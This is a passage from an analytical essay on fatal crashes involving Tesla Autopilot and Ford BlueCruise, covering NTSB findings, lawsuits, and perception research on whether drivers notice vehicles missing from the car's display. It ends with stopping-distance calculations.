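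In January 2020, the NTSB attributed the Delray Beach crash, like the Williston crash, to a truck driver who failed to yield and a car driver who was inattentive because he relied too much on automation. Among the contributing factors, it again cited a design that let the driver disengage from driving, and added Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions for which it was designed. It also blamed NHTSA for failing to develop a way to check that manufacturers build in such limits.

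In 2017 the NTSB said the driver had used the system against the maker's advice. By 2020 it held the maker responsible for leaving that choice to the driver, presumably because a second driver had since died in much the same way. In both crashes, the truck driver had a legal duty to give way, and the crash would not have happened if he had done so.

NHTSA and the NTSB had disagreed about the driver's role from the start. When NHTSA ordered Tesla to explain what kinds of misuse it had considered, it learned that Tesla's engineers had thought about drivers who stop paying attention, fall asleep or become incapacitated. In January 2017 NHTSA concluded that Tesla appeared to have dealt with the unreasonable risks of such misuse. Eight months later the NTSB concluded that monitoring drivers through the steering wheel was not an effective way to keep them engaged. The Williston crash supports the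 NTSB's conclusion, since the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds in 37 minutes and let him carry on after each of seven reminders.

The display is a minor part of this disagreement. NHTSA reviewed Tesla's user interface and noted that its display was larger and its status symbols larger or more prominent than those in comparable cars. The agency counted the steering-wheel icon among the ways Tesla informed drivers about the system's limits, although the icon shows only whether Autosteer is on or available.

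### Who decides where Autopilot may be used

Both crashes happened on roads with cross traffic, for which Autopilot was not designed, according to Tesla's manual. At Delray Beach, 34 roads and driveways joined US 441 within five miles, and guards at the farm estimated that 100 large commercial vehicles went in or out each day. At Williston, the car's software classified US 27A as a "preferred roadway", apparently because of the median, and would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph.

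Tesla held that the driver is responsible. In June 2016, the company said that Autopilot "does not allow the driver to abdicate responsibility" (Insurance Journal, 2017). In a later statement to the NTSB, during the investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, Tesla argued that limits on the operational design domain do not apply to Level 2 systems, "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment." It said that drivers could use Autopilot safely on divided and undivided roads as long as they stayed attentive and ready to take control.

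This argument has some merit, because a Level 2 driver is supposed to be watching the road anyway, and an attentive driver could have braked for the Williston truck whether or not Autopilot was designed for that road. But it depends on drivers knowing which roads are suitable and staying attentive on them. The NTSB cited research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation, and pointed out that cars could already use GPS and map data to identify the type of road they were on.

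Christopher Hart, an NTSB board member, added that the manual's advice to use Autopilot only on "highways and limited access roads" was ambiguous, since US 27A is arguably a highway. He also doubted that many owners read the manual. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that the safeguards that should have kept the driver from using the system on certain roads "were lacking", according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet.

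After Williston, the NTSB made two recommendations to Tesla and five other makers of cars with Level 2 systems:

- H-17-41 asked them to build in safeguards that limit automated control to the conditions for which they designed it.
- H-17-42 asked them to find better ways of sensing how engaged the driver is, and to alert the driver when engagement is lacking.

By the time of the Delray Beach report, Tesla was the only one of the six that had not officially responded.

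Under the first recommendation, Autopilot would have been unavailable on both roads, and each driver would have had to steer for himself. That might not have saved them, since people also drive into trucks without automation, but steering gives a driver a reason to look ahead.

The second would probably have mattered more at Williston, where the driver kept his hands off the wheel for minutes at a time. At Delray Beach a faster version of the same reminder would not have helped. Even the European rule that the NTSB mentioned, which called for a visual warning after 15 seconds with hands off the wheel, would not have triggered a warning within the driver's 7.7 seconds. A camera that tracked his eyes might have detected that he was looking away, if he was.

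Neither recommendation covers what the car's display shows. A manufacturer could adopt both and still use a display that omits a crossing truck without indicating that anything is missing.

### The Banner lawsuit

The Delray Beach driver's widow, Kim Banner, sued Tesla. US law bars using any part of an NTSB report as evidence in a civil action for damages, so her lawyers had to find other ways to establish what Tesla knew, including questioning its engineers.

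Their testimony, described in the previous section, is the case's main addition to the public record. It agrees with what Tesla told the NTSB about its warning and braking systems, and also shows that people at the company knew about the gap in detecting cross traffic before the second crash.

The testimony was about detection, but it implies that *m* in the formula for an empty screen was close to 1 for a crossing truck. An empty lane on the screen therefore gave the driver almost no information about whether such a truck was there. Tesla's engineers were in a position to know this, but a driver who had only seen the display draw the cars around him was not.

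The 2025 appeal ruling in Tesla's favor concerned punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. It did not decide whether Tesla owed ordinary compensation. The court's point about technology that did not exist also does not fully apply to the display, because a carmaker can warn drivers on the screen that the car may not detect crossing traffic even if it has no technology to detect it.

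## Later crashes: hazards missed and hazards detected but not avoided

The two Florida crashes involved trailers crossing the car's lane, a hazard few drivers meet. Later crashes involved a fire truck, a parked SUV and ordinary cars stopped in a traffic lane, so makers cannot solve the problem just by training their software on more pictures of trailers. Two of the cars that hit these vehicles were Fords. The table compares these crashes with the two in Florida.

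| Crash | Did the car detect the hazard? | Did the display draw it? | Did the car warn or brake? | Where was the driver looking? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Williston, 2016 | No | Not recorded | No | Not recorded |
| Culver City, 2018 | Only 0.49 s before impact | Not recorded | Warning, no braking | Disputed |
| Delray Beach, 2019 | Not consistently | Not recorded | No | Not recorded |
| Key Largo, 2019 | Yes, according to the plaintiffs | No record reported | No, according to the plaintiffs | Down, for a dropped phone |
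| San Antonio, 2024 | Not recorded | Not recorded | No braking; warning not recorded | Mostly at the center screen |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | Only 0.4 s before impact | Not recorded | Warning requested in the last 0.2 s, no braking | Forward, probably at a phone |

No row has a record of the drawing, so what each display showed remains an inference from the other columns.

### Detected in the last half second

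On the morning of January 22, 2018, a 2014 Tesla Model S on Autopilot was following a large SUV or pickup in the carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City, California. A fire truck stood diagonally across the lane ahead with its emergency lights flashing. According to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), the vehicle ahead of the Tesla moved right to go around the fire truck three to four seconds before impact. The Tesla had been traveling at about 21 mph, and with no lead vehicle, it sped up toward the 80 mph its driver had set. It detected a stationary object 0.49 seconds before impact and gave a collision warning, but it did not brake. It hit the fire truck at 31 mph, and nobody was hurt.

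An empty lane on the screen would have been correct for about the first minute and a half at Williston, but wrong from the start at Culver City, where the fire truck was already there when the lead vehicle pulled out. If the panel drew the lead vehicle, the lane on the screen emptied at that moment. The driver would also have felt the car accelerate, as it does when the road ahead is clear.

He probably had room to stop. If the Tesla accelerated steadily, the truck was about 115 feet (35 meters) away three seconds before impact. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked fairly hard, at 0.7 g, would have stopped in about 85 feet (26 meters).

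It is unclear where he was looking. According to the NTSB's *Factual Report of Investigation* (2019), he said he was looking forward but didn't see the truck in time. A passenger in a vehicle alongside wrote that he seemed to be looking down at a phone or similar device. Tesla's staff obtained that statement, and the company had an interest in blaming the driver. He also told a police officer that the radio had distracted him. His phone records show no calls or texts in the minutes before the crash, but they don't cover other uses of the phone.

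Investigators had no camera data from the car, and the damage made it unsafe to power up the main display. Even a working display would probably have shown only its state after a restart.

In a statement quoted on the owners' forum Tesla Motors Club, the NTSB blamed the driver's inattention and overreliance on the car's assistance, along with an Autopilot design that let him disengage from driving. The car detected his hands on the wheel for 78 seconds of the 29 minutes that Autopilot was on during the trip.

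A crash in Philadelphia six years later is a better-documented case of late detection. At 3:16 a.m. on March 3, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was traveling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95. Its driver was using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, in a mode that allows hands-free driving on certain highways. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra, and the drivers of both stopped cars died.

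The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) gives the lead-vehicle data that the Ford stored every fifth of a second for the last two seconds.

| Time before impact | Vehicle detected | Likely identity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 to 1.8 s | Moving, 71 meters ahead and about 5 meters to the right | A Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars |
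| 1.6 to 0.6 s | None | |
| 0.4 s | Stationary, 15 meters ahead | The Elantra |

Two seconds before impact, the Elantra was about 209 feet away and the Genesis about 233 feet. The software was therefore tracking the Genesis, which was farther away and moving, and its record contained no trace of the Elantra. A low-resolution image from the Ford's forward camera, taken one second before impact, shows the Elantra in the lane with what looks like a person beside it, but the lead-vehicle record for that moment reads "No vehicle".

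When the system finally detected the Elantra, it gave the detection a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and emergency braking required a 5. The NTSB thinks the detection most likely came from the radar, because the camera never reported a threat. By then, immediate braking at 1 g for 0.4 seconds would have taken only about 9 mph off the Ford's speed.

If the Ford's display used the same data, it would have shown an empty lane for most of the last two seconds. However, the system also tracks objects other than the lead vehicle, and the module does not store data on them. The software may have been tracking the Elantra earlier without placing it in the Ford's lane, in which case a more detailed display could have shown it.

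The Elantra was an ordinary sedan, seen from behind at a slight angle, so unfamiliar shape doesn't explain this crash well, though it is a good explanation for why cameras struggled with the sides of trailers. The Elantra, the fire truck and the crossing trailers were all barely moving along the road, if at all, so a radar could easily misclassify them as background, and to that extent the Florida crashes generalize to other kinds of obstacle.

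### Stationary cars that cruise control ignores

About a week before the Philadelphia crash, another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda CR-V on Interstate 10 in San Antonio at about 75 mph, killing the Honda's driver. The road was lit and straight, and at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. A driver could have seen the Honda from 1,300 feet away, a distance the Ford would cover in about 12 seconds.

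It is unknown whether this Ford detected the Honda. The module that should have stored the detections recorded nothing about the crash, and Ford suggested that the module may have lost power. The NTSB nevertheless listed the system's inability "to detect and respond to" the Honda as a contributing factor. Data from two other modules show that emergency braking was switched on and that the car never requested it, which supports the finding that the system did not respond. The data don't establish that it failed to detect the Honda, because in Philadelphia the system detected a stationary car and still requested no braking.

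Detection might not have made much difference to the cruise control, because both Fords were going faster than 65 mph. Above that speed, the cruise control is designed not to slow for a stationary vehicle, meaning one that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford told the NTSB that it wanted to avoid false alarms from signs and bridges. The owner's manual says that the cruise control is not a crash avoidance system, but it doesn't mention the 65 mph rule.

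A car with such a rule could detect a stopped vehicle, draw it in the correct place and continue toward it at 75 mph without any malfunction. Emergency braking, a separate function, might still respond, but Ford said it would not expect current systems of this type to be confident enough to brake for a stationary vehicle in conditions like these.

Unlike the Tesla cases, the San Antonio crash has a record of the driver's gaze. A camera on the steering column sorts where the driver is looking into zones, with separate ones for the windshield, the center screen and the instrument panel. In the last five seconds before the crash, his gaze alternated between the windshield and the center screen, where he was following directions to a charging station. He apparently did not look in that time at the instrument panel, where Ford puts the BlueCruise status icons.

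He hardly looked at the road either. In one passage, the NTSB puts his forward glances at no more than 0.4 seconds in total, and in another at about 1 second. The car had alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, yet it classed him as attentive throughout the last five seconds. A single forward glance of 0.2 seconds could reset its distraction timer.

Even short glances at a screen can measurably slow a driver's response to a hazard. In a simulator study of manual driving that the NTSB cites, Horrey and Wickens made a hazard appear just after drivers looked back at the road. After glances inside the car of less than 1.1 seconds, drivers responded in 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and collided more often. The San Antonio driver's glances at the center screen lasted 1 to 1.6 seconds.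 A driver who often checks a driver-assist display risks the same kind of delay, even if the display is accurate.

The Philadelphia crash shows why gaze data should be interpreted carefully. The car's camera recorded the driver's gaze as on the windshield for all five seconds, and the system rated her attentive with high confidence. But a still image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark object, probably a phone, above the steering wheel and in line with the road. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice the state's legal limit of 0.08. Shepardson reported for Reuters that Ford pointed to her impairment in its response to the findings.

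### What the Key Largo plaintiffs said the car detected

On April 25, 2019, eight weeks after the Delray Beach crash, George McGee was driving his Model S home from work with Autopilot on. The road ended near Key Largo, Florida, at a T-intersection marked by a stop sign and flashing red lights. The car went straight through and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked on the far side. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Reported speeds range from "more than 50" to nearly 70 mph, perhaps because some accounts give the speed at the intersection and others the speed at impact.

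McGee told police at the scene, "I dropped my phone, and looked down," according to Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025). So he was almost certainly looking at neither the road nor the display.

At the trial in 2025, the plaintiffs presented vehicle data showing that Autopilot had detected the Tahoe but neither warned McGee nor braked, according to Particle.news' *Miami Jury Hears Tesla Autopilot Spotted Parked SUV but Did Not Brake*, a summary of news coverage. The summary doesn't give the time of the detection, the confidence attached to it or the class the software assigned. A detection half a second before impact, as at Culver City, would have left much less time to warn or brake than one five seconds before.

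*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post article by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that Tesla said it did not have the data. A hacker working for the plaintiffs then found it on a chip they had recovered from the car. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its own servers all along. The plaintiffs' lawyers claimed that Tesla had either hidden or lost evidence, including video, while Tesla said it had made a mistake, according to Michigan Public (2025).

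If the car did detect the Tahoe, the software may have had too little confidence in the detection to brake, or it may have placed the SUV outside the car's path, since the Tahoe was beyond the end of the road. A driver can also prevent braking by pressing the accelerator, which overrides Tesla's cruise control, and Tesla argued that McGee had his foot on the pedal. Tesla blamed the crash entirely on him, according to WPLG's *Miami federal jury hears testimony, sees body cam video in Tesla Autopilot* (2025).

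In August 2025 the jury found against Tesla. Tesla on Trial, a website that tracks lawsuits against the company, lists the judgment as appealed. The verdict doesn't establish what the car detected, because jurors could have faulted Tesla for other reasons. For example, the safety expert Missy Cummings testified that Tesla had failed to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads.

Asianet Newsable's *Tesla faces first federal jury trial over fatal Autopilot crash* reports that McGee also told the court he had believed the car would brake if anything was in the way. A driver who believed this and saw a parked SUV on the display would have one more reason to leave the braking to the car.

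### Lead vehicles lost in glare and poor visibility

The newest evidence of missed vehicles concerns Full Self-Driving, which relies on cameras alone. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, 2024, after Tesla reported four crashes in which sun glare, fog, dust or similar conditions may have reduced visibility. On March 18, 2026, the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that could lead to a recall, according to Bloomberg News. In its documents from that month, the agency had not yet determined whether there is a defect. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA (2026).

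The investigation focuses on the software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either gave no warning or gave one only immediately before impact. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) adds that Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, the system "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path".

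NHTSA doesn't say how many of those vehicles the system detected and then lost, and how many it never detected. A driver watching the screen could notice only the lost vehicles, because they would have appeared on it and then disappeared.

The missing alert makes either failure worse. A driver who sees a message about poor camera visibility still doesn't know about a particular truck, but has reason to distrust an empty lane on the screen. Without the message, the display looks as it would on a clear day. Glare and fog also make it harder to see through the windshield, so some drivers may rely on the screen more when the cameras perform worst. NHTSA's documents contain no evidence on whether drivers did so.

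Tesla began working on an update to the warning software in June 2024. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time.

### What each failure does to the display

A display can't show a hazard that the car never detects, and late detection has nearly the same result. If the hazard appears on the display 0.4 or 0.49 seconds before impact, the drawing is correct, but a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react can't use it.

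Unlike a missed hazard, one that the car detects but doesn't act on may appear on the display in plenty of time. Ford's confidence scale shows how this could happen routinely. Suppose a maker displayed every vehicle with a confidence of 2 or more but kept the requirement of 5 for emergency braking. Vehicles at levels 2, 3 and 4 would appear on the screen and look as solid as any other, but the car would not brake hard for them.

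Such a drawing might help by prompting a driver to look up and see a stopped car. But it could also reassure a driver who has already seen the hazard through the windshield that the car will handle it, which a display showing an empty lane can't do. That driver might wait a second or two for the car to brake, and at 75 mph the car travels 110 feet each second.

There is no evidence that any of the drivers in these crashes saw the hazard on a display and left it to the car, or saw an empty lane on a display and took it as proof that the road was clear. In the two crashes with gaze data, the record shows neither driver looking at the instrument panel in the last five seconds. This is modest evidence against the display as an immediate cause in those two cases, but it does not show whether months of watching an accurate display had made either driver trust the car too much.

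### Why so few cases settle so little

Investigators pick crashes that are deadly, unusual or likely to teach them something, so these cases are not a fair sample of the times a car misses a hazard. They leave out the occasions when a driver notices an undetected vehicle and brakes in time. Suppose investigators know of ten crashes into stopped vehicles that the cars had missed. Drivers failed to brake in time for 0.1% of such vehicles if they met 10,000 of them, but for half if they met only 20. The crash files would look the same in either case, and no public count shows which rate is closer to the truth.

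The count of crashes is incomplete. Since 2021, NHTSA has required makers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the crash, but makers can report only the crashes they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. Tesla described limits in its data and labeling that NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. At the Key Largo trial, a Tesla engineer conceded that the company kept no records of Autopilot-related crashes until March 2018, according to Particle.news.

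Studies of whole fleets avoid some of these problems. The NTSB cites an IIHS comparison of Nissan and BMW models, which found that cars with Level 2 systems did not crash less often than similar cars that had only crash avoidance features. But that study compares whole driver-assistance packages, so it can't isolate the effect of the display.

Makers also decide what their driver-assistance systems record. No US rule required Ford to save the detections that made the Philadelphia reconstruction possible, and its module kept only two seconds of detections from before the crash. In 2026 the NTSB asked NHTSA to make recording compulsory. It listed system status, driver alerts and faults as data to record, but not the picture on the driver's screen.

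## Whether drivers notice that a vehicle is missing

Crash files can't show how often drivers notice that a vehicle is missing from the display. An experiment can give a better idea by showing people a vehicle that the car has not detected and then asking what they understood.

### An experiment with eighty viewers

The most direct experiment used the 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class, with its green or gray car icon. In *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation interface* (2020), Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues showed 80 people videos filmed from the driver's point of view, in which the instrument cluster displayed what adaptive cruise control and lane centering were doing. Half of the viewers saw a simple cluster layout and the rest saw a complex one. Half of all the viewers also got a short orientation to the icons beforehand. After each video, the researchers asked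 what the systems had been doing and, if a system had been inactive, why.

According to IIHS, almost all viewers could tell when the cruise control had changed the car's speed or detected a vehicle ahead. Most struggled when the system had not detected a vehicle ahead because the vehicle was initially out of range. Neither the orientation nor the layout affected how well people recognized that the system had missed the vehicle or understood why.

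The orientation helped viewers with lane centering, but not with missed vehicles. Most viewers who had not received it struggled to identify when the steering assistance was temporarily inactive. Many who had received it identified this correctly, although they often couldn't explain the cause. The orientation may have helped only with lane centering because the steering-wheel icon sometimes flashes yellow as it goes from green to gray, which gives trained viewers something to look for. The car icon stays gray when the system has not yet detected a vehicle.

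Mueller and colleagues also found that people understood persistent statuses better than changes that may require action. This suggests that a driver who sees a lead vehicle vanish from the screen at a hilltop may not realize that they should be ready to brake.

Eighty people is a small sample for showing that training has no effect. Suppose that each viewer gave one answer about a missed vehicle and that 30% of the untrained viewers got it right. With 40 people in each half, a standard statistical test would have had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if training raised that share to about 60%. The experiment is therefore decent evidence against a large benefit from this kind of training, but it could easily have missed a modest one.

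Real drivers might do better or worse than the viewers did. The viewers did not have to drive, and they knew questions were coming, so they probably watched the instrument cluster more closely than a driver would. But an owner has months to get used to the icons. The viewers also answered the questions after each video. By then the system may have detected the vehicle, so some wrong answers may reflect poor memory of what the icon had shown earlier.

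The missed vehicle was also a mild case, because a lead vehicle beyond the sensors' range is far away and the car will probably detect it on getting closer. The experiment did not include a truck crossing the road at close range. More viewers would presumably have noticed such a truck through the windshield, but they might still not have noticed that it was missing from the display.

### Why absence is harder to notice than presence

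Research on perception suggests that people have trouble noticing absence in general, not only when driving. According to *Metacognitive asymmetries in visual perception*, far more things are absent than present at any moment, so it is efficient for the mind to represent what is there and treat absence as the default. No light reaches the eye from an absent object, so to conclude that it is absent, a person has to reason that they would have detected it if it had been present. People are accordingly slower to respond to the absence of a faint signal than to its presence, and they find it harder to form associations with absence.

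To interpret an empty lane on the screen, a driver has to reason similarly, but about the car's detector instead of their own eyes. If the car had detected the truck, the display would have drawn it, so the car has probably not detected it. The driver can only infer this if they know what the display normally draws, and at what distance.

Psychologists can measure the difference between detecting presence and detecting absence with visual search, in which people look for a target among other items. When the target is a circle with a line through it, people find it about equally fast however many plain circles are on the screen. When the target is instead the one plain circle among circles with lines, the search takes longer with every circle added. A *Stage 2 Registered Report* notes that the effect goes beyond physical features such as lines. People also search differently for departures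 from their expectations, which are shaped by experience and context.

The effect also occurs in hearing. In an experiment in *Sequential search asymmetry*, people listened to runs of tones and responded to a rare kind of run, which contained a change (up or down) in one condition and was flat (low or high) in the other. The researchers timed each response from the start of the fifth tone, and listeners had between 1.3 and 1.9 seconds after the rare run's last tone to respond. They took significantly longer to respond to both kinds of flat run than to runs with a change.

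Absence is also harder to learn from. In a classic experiment, pigeons saw a lighted key that sometimes had a black dot on it. For one group, a reward was available only when the dot was present, and for the other, only when it was missing. The dot perfectly separated rewarded trials from unrewarded ones for both groups, but the birds that had to respond to its presence learned much better. Psychologists call this the feature-positive effect and have found it in several species, including human children and adults. Often the group that has to respond to a missing feature shows little sign of learning, especially when the feature is inconspicuous. The effect isn't universal, though. In at least one attempt to reproduce it with young children, most of those who had to respond to the missing feature made no errors.

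The driver is in much the same position as the second group of pigeons. In the ordinary situation, the screen shows a model of the vehicle and the car slows down by itself, but when the driver has to brake, no model appears. Drivers would find it far easier to learn from a display that flashed red for every undetected vehicle, but a car cannot flag a vehicle it has not detected.

These experiments used shapes, tones and pigeons, not highway driving, so we can't use them to estimate what share of drivers would fail to notice a vehicle missing from the display. The comparison also applies only to the screen. A crossing truck is a large object visible through the windshield, and a driver who is looking at the road can respond to it without noticing that the display omits it.

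### Comparing the screen with the road

Suppose a driver does notice that a truck is missing from the display and brakes because of it. Several things must have happened, in this order:

1. The driver saw the truck through the windshield.
2. The driver looked at the display.
3. The driver looked for the truck there and didn't find it.
4. The driver concluded that the car had not detected the truck and would not brake for it.

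A driver can notice that a truck is missing from the display only after seeing the truck on the road. By then, they already know everything needed to brake, so the display can't warn the driver about a hazard it omits.

Even a driver who sees a truck could find it useful to notice that its model is missing from the display. A driver who is used to driver assistance may not brake, expecting the car to handle it, and the missing model would show that waiting for the car to brake is a mistake.

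Comparing the screen with the road could help a driver who has plenty of time. A driver approaching stopped traffic half a mile ahead, for example, could see that the display has not drawn the last car in the queue and brake early. But if the display does draw that car, the driver still can't safely wait, because the system may draw a vehicle and not brake for it. The cruise control in the San Antonio and Philadelphia Fords, for instance, was designed not to slow for stationary vehicles at highway speeds. The driver has to be ready to brake either way, so the simpler rule is to brake for anything in the way without consulting the screen.

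Comparing also becomes slower as traffic gets heavier. If there are eight vehicles around the car and the display shows seven, the driver has to check vehicles on the road against the screen until one has no match. If each check takes half a second, which is an invented figure, finding the missing vehicle takes 2.25 seconds on average and 4 seconds at worst. A driver would probably check the most threatening vehicle first, but would already have to know which one that is.

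Drivers must watch the road to notice that a vehicle is missing from the display, and driver assistance does not reliably help them do so. In *Bears in Our Midst*, 31 volunteers drove a 2019 Mercedes-Benz C300 while another vehicle overtook them with an oversized pink teddy bear on its back. Drivers new to Level 2 systems were less aware of their surroundings with the system on, while drivers already familiar with such systems were more aware. Familiar users may differ from new ones in other ways, so the study doesn't show that practice caused the difference. A pink teddy bear on an overtaking vehicle is also easier to notice than a truck that moves into the road for a few seconds.

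### What earlier omissions could teach

A driver who notices that the display has omitted a vehicle might learn something useful for a later trip, even if the omission can't warn them about the truck ahead. A driver waiting at a red light has time to compare the screen with the street. If a truck crosses the intersection and doesn't appear on the display, the driver could learn that the car is bad at detecting crossing trucks and watch for them on the highway. This is the best argument for displaying what the car has detected, because otherwise the driver couldn't tell that it had missed the truck.

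Some evidence suggests that drivers may notice when a vehicle is missing. *Influences on Drivers' Understandings of Systems by Presenting Image Recognition Results* (2021) describes an interface that shows drivers what a Level 2 car's image recognition has found. In the experiment, the interface helped drivers understand the system better and kept them continuously informed of potential risks. Drivers also learn some of a system's limits through ordinary use, such as harsh reactions to cars that cut in, limited braking, and limited detection of a lead vehicle.

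Better understanding of the system seems to improve how drivers respond. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Impact of Driver’s Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies* reports on 78 licensed drivers aged 25 to 65 in a simulator with a full Toyota Camry cab. A modest amount of information about what adaptive cruise control does and where it fails produced large differences between groups in understanding and then in driving. According to *Understanding Adaptive Cruise Control*, a newsletter item about the study, drivers with a strong understanding responded earlier when the system failed to detect an object ahead.

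Differences in what people were taught may explain why training helped the simulator drivers but didn't help people in the Mercedes-Benz experiment recognize a missed vehicle. The simulator drivers learned about the system's limits, while the Mercedes-Benz orientation covered the icons. Knowing that a gray icon means "no lead vehicle detected" doesn't tell a driver when the icon is likely to be gray despite a vehicle ahead. A driver who knows that the cruise control misses certain vehicles can watch the road for them without having to interpret the icon.

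The claim that drivers will learn these limits on their own is the weaker part of the argument. NHTSA tested 24 early adopters of adaptive cruise control in a simulator, on rural, interstate and residential roads. They made few critical errors, and only one failed to respond when a critical event exceeded the system's limits and the car gave an alert. Yet only two of the 24 understood that the cruise control in their own cars did not detect stopped vehicles. These drivers had experience with the technology, and a stopped vehicle is a far more common sight than a truck across a highway. Their good driving is some reassurance, but an alert prompted it, and the car gives no alert for a vehicle it has not detected.

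Studies of drivers over longer periods are not much more encouraging. Safe-D, a US university research program on road safety, found in *Driver Training for Automated Vehicle Technology* that time and experience with driving automation changed people's behavior and attitudes but not their knowledge of the systems. The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review of 59 studies, found that drivers often overestimated what their systems could do in complex situations and that familiarity generally increased trust. Evidence on what owners learn is still limited, and the review called for more studies that follow drivers over time.

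One laboratory result suggests why drivers might learn so little from repeated omissions. In visual search, people often respond faster to a target if they have just searched for a similar one, an effect called priming. *Inter-trial priming does not affect attentional priority in asymmetric visual search* concludes that priming seems to occur only when the target has an extra feature that people consciously perceive, and not when the target is the item without that feature. This is only a hint about drivers, because trials in such experiments are seconds apart, whereas a driver may go weeks between omissions.

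To notice an omission, a driver also has to be looking at the screen when it occurs. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) measured how often drivers looked at several displays for adaptive cruise control. They looked at two of the display types about 2% of the time, and no glance at any cruise-control display lasted longer than 0.73 seconds. If a typical glance lasts half a second, 2% of the time means one glance every 25 seconds. If a truck took 4 seconds to cross the road, there would be about an 18% chance that the driver looked at the display during the crossing.

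Suppose a driver meets one crossing truck a week and the car's screen shows none of them. In twelve weeks, about as long as the Delray Beach driver had owned his Model 3, the driver would look at the screen during roughly two of the crossings, and even then might not notice the omission. Someone who deliberately checks the screen at red lights would find many more missing vehicles, though probably not trucks seen from a car at highway speed.

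The driver could also wrongly conclude that the car detects everything in the end. Most crossing trucks that a driver meets safely are some way off, and a distant truck may be missing from the screen just because it is out of range, which was the correct explanation in the Mercedes-Benz experiment. A driver who has often seen distant vehicles appear on the screen as they get closer could reasonably expect any missing truck to do the same. This is false for a truck that the software cannot recognize from the side, and the driver may not find out until the truck is close.

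Drivers can probably learn from omissions that happen often and in plain view, such as a lead vehicle that disappears from the display at the same hilltop every morning. For rare hazards, drivers learned much more efficiently from the information in the simulator study than they would from months of glancing at a screen.

### How long the driver has

At highway speed, even a quick comparison of the screen with the road can take longer than the driver has. The calculation below uses the same assumptions as the Culver City estimate, a 1.5-second reaction followed by braking at 0.7 g. The stopping distance from speed *v* is

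1.5*v* + *v*² / (2 × 0.7*g*),

where *g* is 32.2 feet per second squared. The first term is the distance covered before the brakes go on, and the second is the braking distance.

| | Delray Beach | Williston |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | 69 mph | 74 mph |
| Distance covered while reacting | 152 feet | 163 feet |
| Braking distance | 227 feet | 261 feet |
| Total | 379 feet | 424 feet |
| The same distance as travel time at the original speed | 3.7 s | 3.9 s |
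| Truck starts across the road | About 4 s before impact | About 6.3 s before impact |
| Time to spare | About 0.3 s | About 2.4 s |

The Delray Beach driver could have stopped in time, but only if he had started to react almost as soon as the truck moved, because he had about 26 feet to spare. If he had first glanced at the touchscreen for 0.73 seconds to see whether the car had detected the truck, the car would have traveled 74 feet during the glance.

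The next table shows what happens if the driver is looking away when the truck starts to cross and begins the 1.5-second reaction only when they look back.

| Time looking away | Delray Beach | Williston |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Stops 26 feet short | Stops 260 feet short |
| 0.73 s, the longest glance FHWA saw | Hits the trailer at about 32 mph | Stops 180 feet short |
| 1.6 s | Hits the trailer at about 53 mph | Stops 86 feet short |
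| 2.5 s | Hits the trailer at 69 mph, before braking | Slows to about 16 mph, with the truck probably just out of the way |

The Delray Beach figures are sensitive to the assumptions. The NTSB recorded a dry road, so the car might have braked at 0.9 g. In that case the driver would have had about 0.75 seconds to spare, just enough for the longest glance that FHWA measured. But it was dark, and if he had needed 2 seconds to react instead of 1.5, he would have hit the trailer at about 23 mph even if he had never looked away. The 4 seconds is also approximate. The figures do show that he had no time to deliberately compare the screen with the road, but they can't establish whether he could have stopped.

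FHWA's glance times may also be too short to represent Tesla drivers. The drivers FHWA observed were looking at simple cruise-control information. The Model 3's drawing is on a touchscreen in the middle of the dashboard and shows more objects, so checking whether a particular truck is missing probably takes longer than checking a single icon. The Ford driver in San Antonio looked at his center screen for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time, although he was following directions rather than checking for vehicles.

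On the other hand, a driver who looks at the display 2% of the time has only about a 2% chance of looking at it when a truck starts to cross. FHWA concluded that the displays in its study did not appear to distract drivers, though it recommended more tests in complex traffic. Other distractions probably take more of a driver's time. In *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed 604 regular users of Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and Autopilot. All three groups said they were more likely to do things unrelated to driving with the system on than when driving unassisted.

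Even a display that detected everything might not have saved the Delray Beach driver. If it drew only vehicles in the car's lane, the truck would have appeared about 2.6 seconds before impact, when its front bumper reached the Tesla's path. A driver who was looking at the screen then and reacted in 1.5 seconds would still have hit the trailer at about 49 mph. To be useful as a warning, the display would have had to draw the truck while it was still at the side of the road.

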